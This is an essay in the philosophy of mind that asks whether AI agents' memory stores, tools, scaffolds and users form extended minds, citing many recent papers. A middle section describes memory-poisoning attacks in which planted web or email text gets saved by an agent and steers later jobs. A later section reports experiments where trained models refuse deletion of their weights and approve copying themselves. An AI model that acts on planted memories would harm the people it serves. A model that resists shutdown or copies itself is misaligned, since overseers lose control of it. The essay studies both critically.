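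The agents with a store lost facts because of how they used it. They couldn't see what they had already saved, so they saved the same requirement several times in different words, and their stores grew to between seven and 17 entries. Each agent read its store only once, when the user asked for the list, and the recall tool returned at most eight entries. Duplicates took some of those eight places and kept other requirements out. All 18 missing facts were in the store. Khan and Lipizzi then added a filter that silently skipped near-duplicates during saving. The averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, and 18 of 20 new runs were perfect.

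They conclude that the agents failed the trust condition, but the evidence points to a failure of access. In every run, the final answer listed exactly the requirements that the read had returned, so the agents seem to have accepted everything they found. But a single read missed facts that the store contained.

Reliability is doubtful too. The agents had instructions to use the recall tool when the user asked for earlier information, and they did. But a traveller's diet matters whenever someone suggests a restaurant, and an agent that checks only when asked for a list will miss those occasions. In the 25-turn version, the agents still read their stores only once. When Khan and Lipizzi later repeated the six-turn experiment, in some runs GPT-5-nano saved the facts but never used the recall tool.

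### An index for the store

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) measures access by how many pages a model has to read, not how long it waits, and treats the model's context window as one page of a larger store. If the store has $N$ pages in no known order, finding an item takes $(N+1)/2$ reads on average. If the store has a tree-shaped index in which each index page points to $b$ others, the model needs at most $\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$ reads. With a million pages and 100 entries per index page, the model needs at most four reads instead of an average of about 500,000. The difference grows over a long job in which the agent adds a page at each step. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total reading without an index, but only slightly more than doubles it with one.

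Mainen tested this by having GPT-4o-mini look up random four-letter strings filed under random four-digit numbers, with ten entries to a page. The model can't have learned these pairings in training. In one condition, Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages.

| Items | Median pages read, no index | Median pages read, correct index | Accuracy, correct index | Accuracy, shuffled index |
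|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 94% |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 100% | 88% |
| 200 | 9 | 1 | 94% | 74% |
| 500 | 21 | 1 | 94% | 58% |

The shuffled index is the most informative part of this experiment for the extended mind because it changes only the candidate part, as in the first half of Kaplan's test. With 500 items, accuracy was 94% with a correct index, 94% with no index and 58% with a shuffled one. A wrong index was worse than none, so GPT-4o-mini was using the index. But it didn't follow the index quite as Twin Otto follows his notebook. When the item wasn't on the page the index gave, the model searched other pages, and with 500 items it read a median of 15.5 pages.

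Mainen also ran some of the tests on random content with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. When the pages were in order but had no index, GPT-5.4 found items by repeatedly halving the range of pages left to search. It needed five reads for 500 items, while GPT-4o-mini lost track and needed 21. With an index, both models needed one read, and GPT-5.4 made no errors. Mainen gave the shuffled index only to GPT-4o-mini, so it isn't clear how far a wrong index would mislead GPT-5.4.

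GPT-4o-mini was also the only model that Mainen tested on familiar content, one-sentence encyclopedia facts about English words. It had to use a two-level index, in which a main index leads to an index for each section. Accuracy was 90% with 100 items but only 27% with 200 and 43% with 500. With 200 items, 22 of 30 trials used up their 100,000-token limit, and in most trials the model never read a page of facts. Mainen attributes this to the model recognising the topics and answering from its weights instead of following the index. The same kind of index had worked perfectly on a list of integers.

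But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same model looked up the same kind of encyclopedia facts through an ordinary one-level index with 100% accuracy at 200 items and 90% at 500. The model seems to have stopped using the store only when the content was familiar and the procedure was longer.

This is the exception that Smart and colleagues allowed for, in which Inga has a notebook but relies on her memory anyway. Mainen also concludes that a model which bypasses its store isn't an extended system, and adds that the model has to treat the store as authoritative. The proposed remedy is to have models build indexes, which requires understanding the content, and have ordinary programs follow them. That would probably make lookups more reliable, but it would also recreate the agency problem, because a program would again do the looking up. Someone who accepts Smart's verdict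 on Digital Andy would then have to say that the improved agent had a less extended memory than the unreliable one.

Mainen says a model with an indexed store is a different cognitive system, not just a model with a tool. The cost theorem doesn't show this, since the theorem applies equally to a clerk with a filing cabinet, and defenders of the embedded view can accept the theorem.

### Entries that someone else planted

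Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes new information that someone has inserted in his notebook by tampering, and they decline to give a definite answer. Suppose a stranger changes "53rd Street" to "51st Street" overnight and Otto doesn't notice. In the morning he can reach the notebook just as easily, he still consults it before going anywhere, and he will accept what it says. By the reliability, accessibility and trust conditions, he already believes that the museum is on 51st Street before he opens the notebook.

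Only past endorsement, the disputed fourth condition, gives a different answer, because Otto never accepted the new address. Clark and Chalmers note that this condition makes belief depend on history, and that one could instead judge only by how the information is now placed to guide action. Parity supports dropping the condition. If a surgeon secretly altered Inga's memory overnight, we would probably say that she now had a false belief about the museum, rather than no belief until she next thought of it, and we should say the same of Otto.

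An attacker can often corrupt an AI agent's memory store without editing it directly. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, study attackers who can't edit an agent's memory but can put text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email. The agent then saves the false information itself. This is more like lying to Otto and letting him write it in his notebook than like forging an entry. Even the past endorsement condition may be met, so far as it applies to software, because the model may have judged the information worth keeping. If so, the planted entry meets all four conditions and has as good a claim to be part of the agent's memory as a true one.

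Automatic trust is a security weakness because a single deception can have lasting effects. A misleading web page normally affects an agent only while the page is in its input. Once the agent saves the page's content, the entry can influence any later job that retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker. The agent then treats the entry as something it knows. Inga might remember that she heard the address from a stranger, but Dash and colleagues say that current systems have no robust way to track where entries came from.

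In tests on two agent systems, about half of the attacks succeeded on average, and agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit. Agents that retrieve readily also come closer to meeting the reliability condition. The agent most like Otto consults its store before every relevant decision and acts on what it finds without checking, so it is also the agent that an attacker can steer furthest with one false entry.

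Dash and colleagues also found that existing defences against malicious text in an agent's input don't fully cover attacks on memory. They look for text that resembles an instruction, but a planted entry may be an ordinary statement of fact. For example, a note saying that the programmer prefers image files looks the same whether it came from the programmer or from a stranger's web page.

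## Judging tools, surrounding software and other copies of a model

A memory store only holds information. An agent's tools, its scaffold and the other instances it works with also process information or carry out actions, so it is harder to say whether each one is part of the agent, a separate agent or part of the agent's surroundings.

### Working out a number and sending an email

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to work out how much faster the new version of a program is and email the result to a colleague. The agent runs a short Python script that averages 500 timings, then calls a tool that sends the email.

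The script passes the parity test. If the model had averaged the timings in its own reasoning, we would say it had worked out the average, so the script's arithmetic should count as part of working it out. The same argument doesn't work for the email, because nothing that happened inside a model would count as delivering a message to someone else. In Kirsh and Maglio's terms, running the script is an epistemic action and sending the email is a pragmatic one. Clark and Chalmers similarly count a Scrabble player's shuffling of tiles on the rack to look for words as thought, not action.

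The same tool can fall on either side of this line. The agent could email the colleague to ask which timings to trust, and use the reply in its calculation. It could also use Python to delete a folder. So we have to judge each call by whether its result comes back to the agent and affects what it works out next.

By Clark and Chalmers's reasoning, a tool that the agent calls only once, such as a script, can be part of the agent's calculation while it runs ("for that time", in the phrase that Akagi picks out) without being part of what the agent knows before or afterwards. They imagine people plugging modules into their brains when they need them, such as one for extra short-term memory, and say that while a module is plugged in, the processes that involve it are as cognitive as if it had always been there. But they would be much less willing to say that Otto had a standing belief if he had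 looked something up in a guidebook just once.

Some tools last longer. If the Python session stays open all afternoon with the timings loaded, and the agent keeps going back to them, the session also works as a memory store. We can then ask how reliably the agent consults the session and whether it trusts what it finds there, though any memory the session provides ends when it closes.

Palermos would probably reject the one-off script, because he requires the two sides to affect each other continuously. A single request and answer is too much like Otto phoning the operator. A long debugging session fits his criterion better, since each error message leads the model to change the script, and each new script produces a different error.

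We also have to decide how much of a tool to include. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, asks whether all of Python becomes part of a system that can run it, and whether a search engine brings in every page it indexes. Trott prefers to ask what belongs to a particular cognitive system, which exists at a certain time and place and has certain causal relations between its components. For a single search, that would include the model, the calls it makes and at least the pages it opens. It is hard to include only those pages, because their place in the results depends partly on how other pages rank, so pages the agent never opened also affected what it read.

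Trott cares about this for a practical reason. A model gets more sums right with a calculator than without one, and someone choosing a maths tutor needs to know which of the two setups produced the good results. But a defender of the embedded view can accept this without counting the calculator as part of a mind.

### When software calls the model

Either the model or the scaffold could take Otto's role. The model is the natural choice, with everything else treated as notebooks, but in Codex the scaffold starts every call, as the app did in the agency problem for Digital Andy. If we take the scaffold as the subject, the model becomes the candidate part. The scaffold calls the model at every step, nearly always gets an answer, and usually carries it out without checking it. The model therefore meets the reliability, accessibility and trust conditions well, as Otto's notebook does.

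The conditions don't specify which component is the centre of the agent and which are possible extensions of it. Clark and Chalmers wrote them for a man with a notebook, where the man is clearly the centre. For an AI agent, there are at least four options: the model, the scaffold, the whole system, or no single centre.

Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's reasons for not choosing the model in the abstract. It is a mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits. These are good reasons not to choose the weights alone, but they don't apply to the model while a scaffold is running it on one programmer's work. The running model interprets the request and chooses the commands. If an engineer swapped the scaffold for another with the same tools and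 rules, the programmer might not notice, but they would notice a much weaker model within minutes.

The scaffold is a better choice of subject in some other systems. Suppose a program sorts email by sending each message to a model with the question "Is this spam?" and moving the message according to the answer. The program determines every step, and the model does one job for it, as a calculator might. In Codex, by contrast, the model's output determines which command runs next and when the loop stops. Many systems fall between these two, with a fixed sequence of stages and some freedom for the model within each. If the scaffold is the subject of the sorting system, it is a subject only in the thin sense of extended computation, since few people would be inclined to say that the sorting program believes anything.

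Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is best seen as an extended system, made up of his organism and the outside resources he relies on. A framework for AI agents that Trott describes fits this view quite well. It counts both the model's weights and the code that engineers write around them as *procedural memory*, meaning knowledge of how to do things. Whether we count the model or the whole system as the agent changes how we describe what happens. Suppose the model outputs a command to delete a folder and a rule in the scaffold blocks it. The log would be the same either way, but we would say that the agent stopped itself if we count the whole system, and that something else stopped it if we count only the model.

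The remaining option is to have no centre. Trott borrows from research on *distributed cognition*, which treats a ship and the people navigating it as one cognitive system. Beckmann and Butlin report a related distinction by the philosopher Derek Shiller. We can start with a physical system and ask whether it has the organisation a mind needs, or start with the pattern of activity and ask which hardware carries it out. The second approach suits AI agents better, because no single machine corresponds to one conversation. But the trust condition is hard to apply to a system without a centre, because nothing in it could trust a notebook, though we could still ask which components contributed to the diagram.

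For most questions about Codex, the model as the scaffold runs it still seems the best choice of subject, because its output directs the loop. The model's role in directing the loop does not show that Codex has a mind.

### Couples, waiters and helper agents

Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mental states couldn't be partly made up of another's. Their main example is an unusually interdependent couple, but they also suggest that the waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might hold that person's beliefs about their favourite meals. A secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might do the same in other areas. This requires a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, which may exist in only one area of life. They add that language is the main link between people in these cases. AI agents can connect in the same way, by sending each other text.

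Suppose an agent has to find every place where a large project uses an outdated function. It starts three helpers, gives each a written instruction and part of the project to search, and waits for their reports. If the helpers start with no memory and stop after reporting, they keep no information between jobs, so they can't hold the lead agent's standing beliefs the way a waiter can remember a regular customer's favorite meals.

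The helpers might still be part of the lead's search while it lasts, because the search would have been part of the lead's own work if the lead had gone through the files itself. A helper has to interpret its instruction and may misunderstand it, which makes the arrangement look more like delegation. But a human collaborator can also misunderstand, and Clark and Chalmers don't treat having a mind of one's own as a bar to being part of someone else's. How the agents work together seems more important. A lead that sends one instruction and reads one report is close to Otto phoning the operator, while a lead and a helper that keep revising each other's plans are much more closely coupled. If the lead repeats every search to check it, it is treating the helpers as advisers.

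The answer doesn't depend on whether the helpers have the same weights as the lead. A developer could use a cheaper model for the helpers, and the instructions and reports would still connect the agents.

Two instances can also affect each other through a shared store, without exchanging messages. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide to how developers build memory systems, gives the example of LangGraph, which keeps each thread's saved state separate from stores that several threads can use. Letta (2026), which makes software for building agents, describes a product in which one agent can hold several conversations at once. The conversations share memory, and the agent can search its messages from any of them.

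If a programmer tells one thread to draw diagrams in plain text and another thread then does so, the two threads are coupled through the memory store. An engineer can confirm this by changing what the first thread saves and checking whether the second thread's diagram changes. But the coupling covers only what one thread saves and the other retrieves.

Letta describes this arrangement as one agent with several conversations. It could also be two agents with overlapping memories, like Gertler's brothers with their shared notebook. The first description works well if the threads work on the same project for one programmer. The second seems better if they serve different people with conflicting instructions, because we would then have to explain each thread's actions separately, even when both had read the same note.

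Suppose two instances have the same weights but no contact, one in Texas and one in California, each working for a different customer. If the first instance's customer changes the request, only that instance's output changes. The two may well give similar answers to the same question, but only because their weights came from the same training. Two people who learned the same poem at school can likewise recite the same lines without affecting each other.

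Otto and Twin Otto have identical brains, but nobody suggests that they share a mind. Two instances of one model with different notes are in much the same position. Having the same weights may make it easier for them to work together, for example if each can easily interpret the other's notes, but something still has to carry the notes between them.

### Threads and characters

If the same weights don't make two instances one subject, we need some other reason to say that a user is talking to the same thing throughout a conversation. Chalmers's reason is that the instances form a thread, a series in which each instance is the *successor* of the one before. By his definition, quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), an instance succeeds another if it receives the earlier one's conversation history, including the latest exchange, as its context. Chalmers compares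 succession to memory, and a thread can continue when the conversation moves to a different server or even a different model.

Congdon objects that one could switch between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token. He hasn't tried this but expects the reply would still be coherent, and he concludes that any threads last only one token. Under the definition, however, the whole conversation is one thread, because each model would receive the history so far. The example does show how little one moment of a thread needs to have in common with the next.

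Beckmann and Butlin have a stronger objection, based on how models work. As a model processes text, it keeps intermediate results for each token and uses them when producing later tokens. They calculate that Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 64,000 links to earlier positions by the 101st token. Some of the information these links carry resembles a plan. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked Claude to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A representation of the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, which was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

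If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the intermediate results, and might finish the line with "habit" instead. When the same model moves to another server, it usually recomputes the results from the transcript and gets almost exactly the same ones. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that changing the model brings in a new mind, while moving to another server may only interrupt the old one.

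Neither view implies that a shared store turns two conversations into one subject. By the definition Congdon quotes, two threads with one store are still two threads, because retrieving a note is not the same as receiving a whole conversation history. Someone who likes Chalmers's comparison with memory could loosen the definition, because a thread that can search all of another's messages has inherited a good deal of its history. This is harder to argue on Beckmann and Butlin's view, because the second conversation gets none of the first one's intermediate results and processes the note as new text. The store might still be external memory for each conversation, as the notebook is for Otto. But if the service changes models partway through, it is as though Otto's notebook had passed to someone else.

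In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) look for the mind in the conversation instead of the model. They are replying to Jonathan Birch's argument that the companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion, because different machines may handle each step of the conversation and only a written record connects them. Keeling and Street answer that the *character*, the person-like thing with apparently stable traits, arises between the user and the model as each predicts what the other will do, and was never inside any of those machines.

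Keeling and Street base this on Daniel Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off by simple rules, and some groups of cells form a "glider" that moves across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict what will happen with much less work than someone who tracks every cell, and for Dennett this is enough to make gliders real. Keeling and Street argue that we similarly need to attribute beliefs and desires to the character to predict the conversation efficiently. The argument doesn't make the characters in a Dungeons and Dragons game real, because the players' own minds explain the game more simply. They offer their view as plausible and don't try to prove the theory of mind behind it.

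A character of this kind can survive a change of model because the pattern is recorded in the conversation. It may also be the easiest of the three subjects to extend through a shared memory store. If the store carries a character's projects and manner into a new conversation, and the same beliefs and desires predict what happens in both, there is some reason to say that one character remembers the earlier conversation. Without the store, the same model might produce a very similar character for another user, but that character would know nothing about the first conversation. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that a mind could consist of a model and one of its personas, which might include conversations with no information passing between them. This view groups conversations by similarity, which doesn't make information from one available in another.

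### What models say about themselves

Another approach is to ask the model what it is. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested how far training can change the answer. *The Artificial Self*, an earlier paper by Raymond Douglas and colleagues, listed identities a model could adopt, including its weights, an instance, a persona and a system that includes its scaffold. Douglas and colleagues changed models' identities through prompts and argued that this can affect behaviour as much as changing their goals.

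Hao and Ho took five models with downloadable weights and trained copies of each on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to. One set of copies learned to identify with their weights, another with one running process and its live context, and a third with their weights together with the tools, access and memory they act through. Others learned to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences. No set identified with memory alone. The training answers covered what counts as the same self and when it ends, and a separate model checked that none of them expressed a preference or intention.

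The researchers then described a second deployment with the same weights, memories, goal, preferences and tools, running independently elsewhere. They asked whether this second deployment was the model itself, whether it could take over if the current deployment were shut down and deleted, and whether to make another copy that no task required. The table shows average percentages across the five models.

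| Trained to identify with | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts it as a replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Running process and context | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |
| Weights, tools, access and memory | 90 | 91 | 14 | 68 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
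| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |

The first column is the least surprising because the training included questions about what counts as the same self. The other columns show that the models applied what they had learned to decisions they had not seen in training. A model that identifies with its weights can accept deletion if the same weights survive elsewhere, but one that identifies with a single process loses itself whether or not those weights survive.

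Hao and Ho also asked the models to approve changes that would end one possible self, such as deleting every copy of the weights. They report that each kind of training made models reject the loss of whatever they identified with more often than untrained models, by 8 to 52 percentage points. The rates they list for each model support this for only three of the five selves compared. On average, models trained to identify with their weights refused to have them deleted in 71% of decisions, against 53% for untrained models. The rates were 62% and 29% for ending the process, and 82% and 39% for ending the model family. For goals, both rates were 69%, and for preferences, training lowered the rate from 97% to 91%. The reported increases are closer to the differences between each trained group and the other trained groups. Those differences still show that it matters which self a model learns,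 but not that every kind of training increased resistance.

The untrained baseline is also unreliable in places. One of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision about deleting its weights in only nine of 64 attempts. All the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers trained each variant only once.

The first column of the table is the most useful result on boundaries. The identical deployment is another case in which two copies share the same weights but have no contact. Its relation to the model is the same in every row, yet the share of models calling it "me" ranges from 0 to 90%. We can therefore learn a good deal about a model's training from its answer, but very little about where its boundary is. The answer would be better evidence of the boundary if it changed when an engineer disconnected the memory store and changed back when the engineer reconnected it. But an engineer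 who can do that can also check directly whether the store affects what the agent does.

A self-description could still change the boundary indirectly. A model that regards its store as part of itself might consult it more often and trust it more, which would bring it closer to meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Hao and Ho didn't give the models real tools or stores, so they couldn't test this, but their results give little sign of it. One proposal would have moved a model's memories to another system and left the model without them. The refusal rate, averaged across models, was 22% for those trained to count memory as part of themselves, 43% for untrained models and 67% for those that identified with their running process and context. When the models chose three things to carry over to a new deployment, those trained to count their tools as part of themselves kept the tools 74% of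 the time, compared with 81% for untrained models.

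## Judging a person who relies on a model

Clark and Chalmers designed their test for people, so it should be easier to apply to someone who uses a model than to the model itself. Nobody doubts that the user has a mind, and we don't have to choose between weights, instances and threads to find the subject. It is harder to identify what might count as part of the user's mind, because people use models in different ways.

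Three invented users rely on AI in different ways. Nora asks a chatbot a question every week or two, such as when a bridge near her house opened. Leo has talked to the same assistant every day for three years. It keeps notes on the people he meets, the restaurants he likes and what his doctor tells him, and he asks it before doing almost anything. Ruth runs a small charity and has given an agent access to her email. It decides which invitations to accept, drafts replies, and sends most of them without showing her.

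### Nora, Leo and Ruth

If the chatbot were part of Nora's memory, she would have known when the bridge opened before she asked, and she clearly didn't. She nearly always acts without consulting the chatbot, so she fails the reliability condition. Once she has read the answer, she either remembers it in the ordinary way or forgets it. But if she spent an evening working through a proof with the chatbot, her reasoning might extend to it for that evening.

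Leo is the closest to Otto. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, imagines someone very like Leo, called LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot's record of past conversations to remind him of his favourite places in New York. The chatbot is easy to reach, he trusts it, and it lets him remember what he couldn't remember alone. Osler concludes that LLM-Otto's remembering is highly integrated with the chatbot, but treats integration as a matter of degree, measured on Heersmink's dimensions. Leo, however, never sees his notes. The scaffold fetches some of them and the model writes an answer, so the candidate part could be the notes alone or the notes together with the model that reads them.

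The conditions describe how a subject retrieves and uses information. Ruth retrieves nothing, even though she seems to meet the conditions best of all because her agent handles every email and she trusts it completely. Suppose the agent declines an invitation for 4 March and she never hears about the event. It would be odd to say that she believes she is busy that day. Otto has to read his notebook before it can affect where he goes, whereas the information in Ruth's agent guides its actions without her seeing it. If the agent is part of her, it must be part of a process such as running the charity's correspondence, and then we need some reason to call that process hers.

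### What a notebook doesn't do

The accessibility condition assumes that the information already exists, as it does in Otto's notebook, where he can read what he wrote. A generative model fits this condition less easily because it composes its answers. If Leo asks a model which of two friends would enjoy an opera and his notes don't contain the answer, the model will work one out, and there is no reason to think Leo already believed it.

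Osler's example is more worrying. LLM-Otto asks his chatbot for his favourite places, and the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that doesn't exist, so he searches Manhattan for it. The chatbot might even show him a generated picture of himself there, which could give him an apparent memory of the visit. Osler places the mistake in the remembering itself, which spans the man and the chatbot. That may be fair once he has read the list, but the stored conversations never mentioned the museum, so he had no false standing belief before he asked. Human memory also fills gaps with invention, so composing an answer doesn't disqualify the chatbot on its own, but it matters how much of the answer comes from the record.

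Models usually sample their output, so the same question can get different answers. If Leo's assistant would put his dentist on 53rd Street eight times out of ten and on 51st Street the other two, it is unclear what he believes before he asks. This inconsistency is also a problem of access, and it becomes a problem of trust if Leo notices and starts checking the answers. It should be much less serious when the assistant copies an address from a note than when it makes a judgment about opera.

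The reliability condition is hard to apply to models because companies can change them overnight. Osler takes an example from the philosopher Robert Clowes, whose Cloud-Otto keeps a list of favourite places in an app. When the company changes its free service, the app starts returning the ten most popular places instead of his favourites. He doesn't notice and goes where it sends him. He still consults and trusts the app, so the three main conditions imply that his beliefs about his favourites changed when the company changed its pricing. Clark and Chalmers could answer, as they did about the thief, that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, but surgeons hardly ever do this and companies often update their services. Leo's notes could also survive an update that changed how the model interprets them, which is a reason to think the notes alone are a better candidate than the notes and model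 together.

Generated text most obviously fails the condition of past endorsement, since the user neither wrote nor approved it. Even approving every item may not satisfy the condition. Osler describes how Apple Photos assembles a family's Christmas pictures from different years into a montage with sentimental music. The user took all the photographs, but the software selected which to include and created the story of a family that never argues.

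*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that good use of a language model cannot meet the trust condition, because the condition requires automatic endorsement, which is the main way that teams of people and AI go wrong. Someone who uses a model well therefore consults it, but it doesn't become part of their mind. Careless users would then have more extended minds than careful ones, as with Record and Miller's drivers. But a careful user who argues with a model for an hour may still be thinking with it.

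### Hybrid thinkers and AI extenders

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that readily incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. *Doom Researching* (2026) credits him with the idea of *extended cognitive hygiene*, the critical habits people need if the thinking they delegate is to support their own. People now have to be careful about which mental work they let AI do, as well as which ideas they accept.

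A defender of the embedded view can accept all of this history. People have used writing for thousands of years, and philosophers still disagree about whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, so a long record of relying on tools doesn't settle whether they are part of the mind. Hygiene also fits badly with automatic endorsement. Clark answered Pritchard that the brain weighs its sources without our noticing. That is plausible for a notebook someone has used for years, but less so for a chatbot, because its description of an invented museum reads just like its description of a real one and gives the brain little reason to doubt it.

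Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), define a *cognitive extender* as something outside the person, physical or virtual, that is coupled to them so as to enable or improve their cognition, and whose benefit disappears entirely when it is removed. The definition doesn't mention endorsement. Losing the extender may leave the person less capable than they were before using it, if their own ability has withered in the meantime. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write $A[E]$ for a person $A$ extended by $E$, $A + E$ for two parties working together, and $A \leftarrow E$ for a person whom $E$ has replaced.

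For example, someone who has a program translate a novel has outsourced the work. Someone who studies the output and picks up better phrasing has learned something and no longer needs the program for that phrasing. Only a third kind of user counts as extended, one who knows a little of both languages and works through the text with the program, correcting sentences that make no sense. Together, the person and the program can produce a better translation than either could alone.

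The definition gives sensible results for the three users. If their AI tools disappeared, Nora would keep what she learned about the bridge, while Leo would lose most of what his assistant gave him. Ruth, who has outsourced her letters, depends on AI the most, but it extends her the least, if at all.

However, losing a benefit when something is removed shows only that a person depended on it. The translator would also lose the benefit of a desk lamp, so the word "coupled" has to exclude the lamp, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that the lines are sometimes blurry. They also call the program's lack of autonomy "crucial" to its being an extension and not a collaborator, yet they accept that an autonomous parent can extend a child. So autonomy can't rule something out by itself. The translation program seems to count as an extension because the person stays in control of the task.

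### Words the user was about to write

Before she had an agent, Ruth used an email program that suggested the next few words as she typed. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that neither ordinary intention nor the extended mind describes this kind of writing well. They compare it to a conference speaker trying to describe Gilles Deleuze's prose. When a colleague offers "abstruse", the speaker accepts the word and carries on, expressing their own opinion with someone else's word.

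Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term *midtended* cognition for cases where a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of a person's intentional creation of something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. Barandiaran had introduced the term with Almendros in *Transforming Agency* (2024). Theories of extended cognition mostly assumed that only the person generates anything. On that assumption, the more smoothly someone uses a tool, the more they control it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's counterexample is a smart tennis racket that anticipates the player's swing and alters it, while the player may feel only an easy stroke.

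They measure such cases along two dimensions. *Depth* is how finely the two contributions interlock, from whole texts through sentences, words and letters to the body and brain. *Width* is how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read or written. Exchanging whole emails or paragraphs counts as conversation, and midtended cognition begins at a finer scale. The word suggestions Ruth gets therefore qualify, but her agent's finished drafts don't, even if the agent knows her style well.

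The weak point is the definition, which treats the system's contributions as becoming constitutive but gives no way to tell whether they have. A defender of the embedded view would say that the program suggested a word and Ruth chose it. The sense of authorship doesn't help much either. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo allow that people may adopt a suggestion because they were about to write it, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own writing is worse. If Ruth accepts forty suggestions in a row without reading them properly, she may still feel that she wrote the email. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo even consider words that a person would have chosen if they had read a theory that they never in fact read. By that standard, almost any good suggestion could be the user's own.

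### Six months with an assistant

Zhimin Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, tries to turn the question into one that experiments can answer. The proposal is that an AI system can begin as a model of someone's planning, tastes or way of writing and gradually become part of how that person thinks. It requires three things:

1. *Bidirectional adaptation*. The system learns how this particular user decides, and the user changes in ways that depend on this particular system. Zhao suggests that this should last for at least six months.
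2. *Functional equivalence*. People can't tell the system's output from the user's in a blind test, it copes with new situations about as well as the user does, and its internal structure matches the user's, for example by treating as similar the things the user finds similar.
3. *Causal coupling*. Changing the system changes what the user goes on to think or do, and changes it differently from how it would affect other people.

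Zhao writes the basic requirement for causal coupling as

$$P(H_{t+1} \mid do(A_t := a')) \neq P(H_{t+1}),$$

where $A_t$ is the state of the AI system at time $t$, $H_{t+1}$ is the user's state at the next step, and $do$ means that an experimenter sets the system's state instead of just observing it. For Leo, the experimenter could alter one of his notes and see whether he goes to a different restaurant.

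Zhao makes five predictions. The first is that AI systems will predict a user's decisions almost as well as the user can. For example, if people can predict their own next-day scheduling decisions with 75% accuracy, the AI has to reach 69%, because Zhao allows a shortfall of 8% of the human figure. Zhao also predicts that the AI's messages will be indistinguishable from human ones, that long-term users will come to think in ways that reflect the AI, and that changes in users and models will correlate. The most speculative prediction is that AI will judge people's stress, tiredness and mood about as well as human observers do. The theory fails if accuracy stops improving for more than two years despite at least ten times as much data, or if users don't measurably adapt.

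All five of these predictions could come true without AI becoming part of anyone. An advertiser could secretly build a model that predicted Leo's choices and imitated his emails. Leo's habits could also come to match his assistant's, as happens between people who share an office for years. Zhao sets the threshold for adaptation by measuring how much one human collaborator's behaviour reveals about the other's. An assistant that passes is therefore about as closely linked to Leo as a colleague would be, and we usually think of a colleague as a separate person. This measure, mutual information, is also very high for a user who copies whatever the system suggests.

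Zhao considers a different objection the most serious. It holds that an accurate model of Leo needn't be part of his mind, just as an accurate model of the weather isn't part of the atmosphere. Zhao replies that a weather model stands outside the weather, whereas the assistant is in a continuous loop with Leo. This reply is open to Adams and Aizawa's complaint about coupling. A weather model that directed cloud-seeding aircraft and learned from the rain that followed would be in a loop with the atmosphere, but it still wouldn't be part of it. A better reply for Zhao would be that simulating a calculation gives the answer, whereas simulating rain doesn't make anything wet. That reply depends on functionalism, which Zhao openly assumes.

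The theory also conflicts with the case of Otto, whose notebook Clark and Chalmers count as part of his mind. Zhao builds on their work but puts notebooks at the lowest of five levels of integration, as storage and mere tool use. A notebook doesn't adapt to its owner, so if all three criteria are necessary, Otto's isn't part of his mind. Zhao differs even more clearly from Hernández-Orallo and Vold on Ruth's case. Zhao describes companies that build agents from an employee's messages and decision records to answer colleagues and approve requests in the employee's place. Zhao expects such agents to become more integrated with the employee as they improve, while Hernández-Orallo and Vold would say that the employee had been replaced.

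### A part or a second agent

When a friend tells Nora that the museum is on 53rd Street, she believes it on the friend's word, and nobody thinks that the friend has become part of her mind. Philosophers call this *testimony*. Asking a chatbot seems to be naturally described the same way, provided that a chatbot can tell anyone anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) argues that certain chatbots are edge cases, capable of *proto-assertion*, which falls short of full assertion. The philosopher Billy Wheeler asks whether people learn from robots as they do from speakers or as they do from instruments such as thermostats. According to a summary of his paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), he notes that testimony involves social trust, and that people may come to see robots as able to offer testimony because of how they treat robots.

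Even if chatbots can't testify, that doesn't make them parts of their users. A thermometer can't testify either, and it doesn't become part of a person's mind when they read it.

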